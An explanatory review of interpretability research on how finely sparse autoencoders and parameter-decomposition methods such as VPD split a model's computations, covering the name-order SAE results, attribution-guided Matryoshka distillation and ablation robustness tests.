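Suppose p, c and s are perpendicular unit vectors for punctuation, commas and full stops. A comma produces the activation vector p + c, and a full stop produces p + s. In one model, later layers use only the p component. Replacing every comma's vector with a full stop's would leave the output unchanged, so there is no need to split "punctuation". In another model, later layers also use the s component, because a capital letter usually follows a full stop. The same replacement changes the prediction, so the decomposition has to distinguish full stops. Sparsity, description length and agreement between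 training runs depend only on the activations, so if both models have the same activations at this layer, these measures will be the same for both, even though only the second model needs the split.

The criterion still leaves some choices to researchers. Almost any change to an activation has some effect on the output, so they have to decide how small an effect to ignore. They also have to choose which inputs to consider, since later layers could treat commas and full stops alike in abbreviations but not at the end of a sentence. Engels and colleagues set aside their functional definition of irreducibility because it required choosing inputs.

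### Ten latents for a two-way distinction

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports an early case in which SAEs split a distinction that the model seems to use whole. The paper studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that the model identifies the repeated name and where it first appeared, then copies the other name. Three attributes therefore describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name and their order, which has only two possible values.

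They computed a direction for each value of each attribute by averaging the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. Three of these directions, one per attribute, were enough to rebuild an activation well. To change an attribute, they swapped the direction for its current value with the direction for a new one. The model's answer matched the one it gave when they inserted the activation from a prompt that really had the new value more than 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that two directions are enough for order.

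SAEs trained on the same prompts often used ten or more latents to represent order in one of the attention heads that copy the name. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same order. These groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain this, because SAEs with different seeds or training sets found more similar latents for order than chance would predict.

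Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation that drew activations from two Gaussian clusters, each spread equally in every direction. For any L1 penalty, even with unlimited data, a suitable SAE with many randomly chosen latents has a lower loss than the ideal SAE with two latents, one for each cluster.

Extra latents can lower the loss by reconstructing the random variation within a cloud. Take a direction perpendicular to both centres, and suppose an input lies at a distance z along it. A latent with activation a in that direction changes the loss by

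(z − a)² + λa − z²

The best activation is z − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (z − λ/2)² whenever z is greater than λ/2. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 and λ is 2, z exceeds λ/2 on 16 per cent of inputs. A larger penalty λ makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because a Gaussian has no upper limit. The loss therefore rewards latents for variation that the model may never use.

Makelov and colleagues caution that splitting the two-valued order attribute into many latents isn't necessarily a failure, because the attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations. If so, the sparsest description isn't a good guide to the units the model uses.

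They found another mismatch in the same attention head, which uses both the repeated and the non-repeated name. Removing either name had about the same effect on the model's preference for the right answer. Yet the SAEs learned clear latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones, apparently because the directions for the non-repeated names were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank those directions, the SAEs learned more latents for repeated names. What the SAEs learned depended more on a feature's size in the activations than on its importance to the model.

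### Keeping the latents that affect the output

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* selects latents by their effect on the model's predictions. It starts with a Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups favour general latents, and scores the latents in the smallest group. A latent's score on a token is its activation multiplied by the slope of the prediction loss along its decoder direction, ignoring the sign. This is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change without the latent. For example, an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1 give a score of 0.2.

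The method in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by a high percentile of their scores across tokens and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total. It then trains a new SAE that keeps these latents' encoder directions but learns everything else from scratch, and repeats the selection. After seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents in each SAE, the paper reports a core of 197 latents that passed both of the last two selections.

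In a check, an SAE trained with a core of 197 random directions almost stopped using them during training, while an SAE with a selected core kept using its core. SAEs built around the 197 latents matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. The gains were clearest on absorption and on RAVEL, a test of whether edits can change one fact about something without changing others. But automated interpretability scores fell sharply for the SAEs with the fewest active latents.

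The number 197 depends on the 90 per cent cut-off, the size of the smallest group and the sparsity level, so it isn't an estimate of how many features the model has. Many of the same latents reappeared from round to round at only two of the sparsity levels the researchers tried, 160 and 320 active latents.

The scores also measure how important a latent is, not whether it is indivisible. In a model that treats commas and full stops alike, separate latents for the two could both score highly. The percentile does favour broad latents, but partly because they fire more often. At the 99th percentile, the paper's example, a latent that fires on fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled tokens scores zero however much it affects the output when it fires, so a rare but dangerous feature would be left out of the core.

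### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition applies the functional criterion more directly, because it splits the weights themselves instead of the activations. If later layers respond only to punctuation in general, they might contain a rank-one weight matrix upᵀ, which reads how much of p is present and writes that amount of another direction, u. In the model that also predicts a capital letter after a full stop, the matrix would be upᵀ + vsᵀ, where v makes a capital letter more likely. The natural decomposition then has one component for all punctuation and another for full stops.

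*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the attribution-based method in January 2025. The components must add up to the model's original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k that contribute most, and trains them to reproduce the model's output together. To keep components simple, it penalises those that use more ranks or layers than necessary.

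This is expensive because every component is as large as the model. It also requires researchers to choose k, much as they choose L0 for a TopK SAE. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. They also replaced k with a learned estimate of each subcomponent's causal importance on each input. The estimate g runs from 0, if the model can do without the subcomponent, to 1, if it needs all of it. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

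m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. The output should stay the same whatever the values of r, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a whole language model with a method called VPD. VPD uses both random values of r and the most damaging values a second optimiser can find.

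| Method | Unit | How it tests which units an input needs | Largest model in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (2025) | A component as large as the model | Keeps the k with the highest estimated contributions | Toy models |
| Stochastic (2025) | A rank-one piece of one matrix | Shrinks the others by random amounts | Toy models |
| VPD (2026) | A rank-one piece of one matrix | Shrinks the others by random and by worst-case amounts | A four-layer language model with 67 million parameters |

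VPD's loss has five terms. Two measure how much the output changes under random and worst-case shrinking of the subcomponents. A third penalises the importances, and a fourth penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. The last penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

### Why a component resists splitting

An SAE can lower its loss by replacing a punctuation latent with separate latents for commas and full stops. Suppose VPD tried to split the matrix upᵀ in the same way:

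- **Comma piece:** u(½p + ½c)ᵀ
- **Full-stop piece:** u(½p + ½s)ᵀ
- **Leftover:** −½u(c + s)ᵀ

The correct output on a comma, p + c, is 1 in the direction u. The comma piece contributes 1, the full-stop piece ½ and the leftover −½. All three together give 1, and so does the comma piece alone, so this split would pass a test that removed both unneeded pieces together. But removing only the leftover gives 1.5, and removing only the full-stop piece gives 0.5. VPD rejects the split because it requires the output to stay correct whichever combination of unneeded pieces is removed. The single component upᵀ always gives 1, because there is nothing else to remove.

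Cutting upᵀ into two equal halves also fails, because both halves would be needed on every punctuation mark, which would double the penalty on importance.

VPD also has a fourth term, which encourages splitting. One rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations that the model uses on different inputs, and separating them doesn't reduce the total importance. This term adds a penalty of about n·log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens. The penalty is 9,967 for one subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens, and 8,969 in total for two that are each fully important on 500. The penalty would also be lower after the bad split between commas and full stops, so only the ablation test prevents that split.

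Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether splitting stops in practice by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. When they enlarged transcoders from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

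This is the clearest case of a decomposition that stops growing before its capacity runs out. The exact number of subcomponents is less meaningful, because it depends on the definition and the settings. Bushnaq and colleagues count 9,972 in use in the main decomposition under a slightly different definition. They tune the penalty on frequency by hand, and they say that too weak a penalty produces fewer subcomponents, which mix unrelated functions. The experiment varied capacity but kept the rest of the objective fixed, so it doesn't show that other reasonable settings would give the same components.

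Subcomponents are also pieces of computation, rather than features in the sense of properties of the input. A subcomponent that reads a direction might serve any number of features that share that direction. A computation that uses several dimensions or layers needs several subcomponents, which researchers then have to group. VPD's grouping method has a setting that trades the number of groups against their complexity, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully. Researchers therefore still have to choose how finely to group subcomponents, although Bushnaq and colleagues found most of them interpretable without grouping.

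Splitting can also stop too early. A comment on the LessWrong post of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token, because they would all be important at the same times. In the 67-million-parameter model, the two subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, so the concern is also a practical one.

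### How strict should the test be?

The case against splitting depends on preserving the output under every combination of ablations, which VPD only partly does. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. An optimiser searching for harmful ablations raised the divergence to 0.83 with 20 steps, 3.8 with 80 and 40 with 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the output a great deal.

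We shouldn't expect complete robustness, however, because in superposition, circuits that the model isn't using still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 such circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 0.3. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, which could change the output even though the model used none of these circuits. To make this harder, the standard evaluation applies the same ablations to a whole batch of inputs, so the adversary has to find faults that recur across inputs.

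Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations researchers would realistically perform, and on which inputs. The functional criterion is therefore partly practical, because whether something counts as one unit in the model depends on which interventions we care about.

### Choosing the grain for the task

Some researchers would accept this for SAEs as well, and choose whatever dictionary works best for a task, whether or not its latents are the model's real units. Someone monitoring text for punctuation can use a broad latent, while someone studying capital letters needs one for full stops.

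Wider dictionaries are not always more useful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests, as finding that larger SAEs reconstruct activations better but often do no better, or do worse, on practical tasks. This decline depends partly on the SAE's design, and Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoid it. When labelled examples were available, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations often matched or beat SAE latents.

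The text an SAE is trained on can greatly affect how well it works for editing. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the name task and could change the order of the names by editing two to six latents. With SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to edit 32 or more for a noticeable effect, and these SAEs controlled the model no better than task-trained SAEs with random decoder directions. They hadn't tuned any of these SAEs thoroughly, so better ones might narrow the gap.

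VPD offers a more precise way to edit a model, but not yet a better one. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". A small trained add-on to the same matrix made the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit when trained on 947 examples. When trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on other text. The researchers chose emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to deal with them, so most edits would probably be harder.

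Researchers who trace circuits often adjust by hand how fine the decomposition is. An attribution graph shows how strongly the latents active on a prompt influence each other and the output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers made such graphs for their model Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped latents with related roles into "supernodes". To explain how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they put several latents about Texas in one group. When they replaced this group's activity with the activity of a California group, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the group works as a unit in this prompt, but the same latents might need separating in a prompt about Texan law or food.

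The choice of grain depends on a task, but it isn't arbitrary, because a description chosen for that task can still fail to fit the model. Makelov and colleagues described the name prompts in several ways, and not all of the descriptions gave directions that reconstructed the activations well. A more detailed description gave directions that closely matched the original three attributes under a change of variables. Makelov and colleagues accept, though, that very different descriptions could fit equally well, so there may not be a single best one.

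### Is a complete inventory still possible?

The main objection to choosing the grain by task is that it gives no complete list of what a model represents. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned anything dangerous can't specify every relevant task in advance.

One reply is that an inventory can be complete without having a single correct level of detail, as the two dictionaries for coloured shapes are. But this helps less when a researcher is searching for a particular concept. If deception were spread over hundreds of narrow latents, the researcher could look at each one without noticing what they had in common.

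Bushnaq and colleagues' more ambitious reply is to combine explanations of separate tasks into one explanation of the whole model. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. A lookup table with a separate component for every input fails this test, because components for other inputs interfere. Robust decompositions pass it, so researchers could start with a narrow task such as closing brackets and gradually cover more of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues also propose learning how much each subcomponent matters on an input, so that one decomposition could supply both short, rough explanations and long, accurate ones.

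It isn't clear that VPD is robust enough for this yet. Using only the subcomponents with non-zero importance on each token, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. But VPD has one advantage over SAEs for making a complete inventory. Its subcomponents and the leftover always add up to the original weights, so anything missing from the subcomponents must be in the leftover. Removing the leftover while keeping every subcomponent raised the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, which suggests that the leftover contains little that matters for ordinary text. A mechanism that the model never uses on the training text is harder to find, because the objective doesn't reward giving it its own component.
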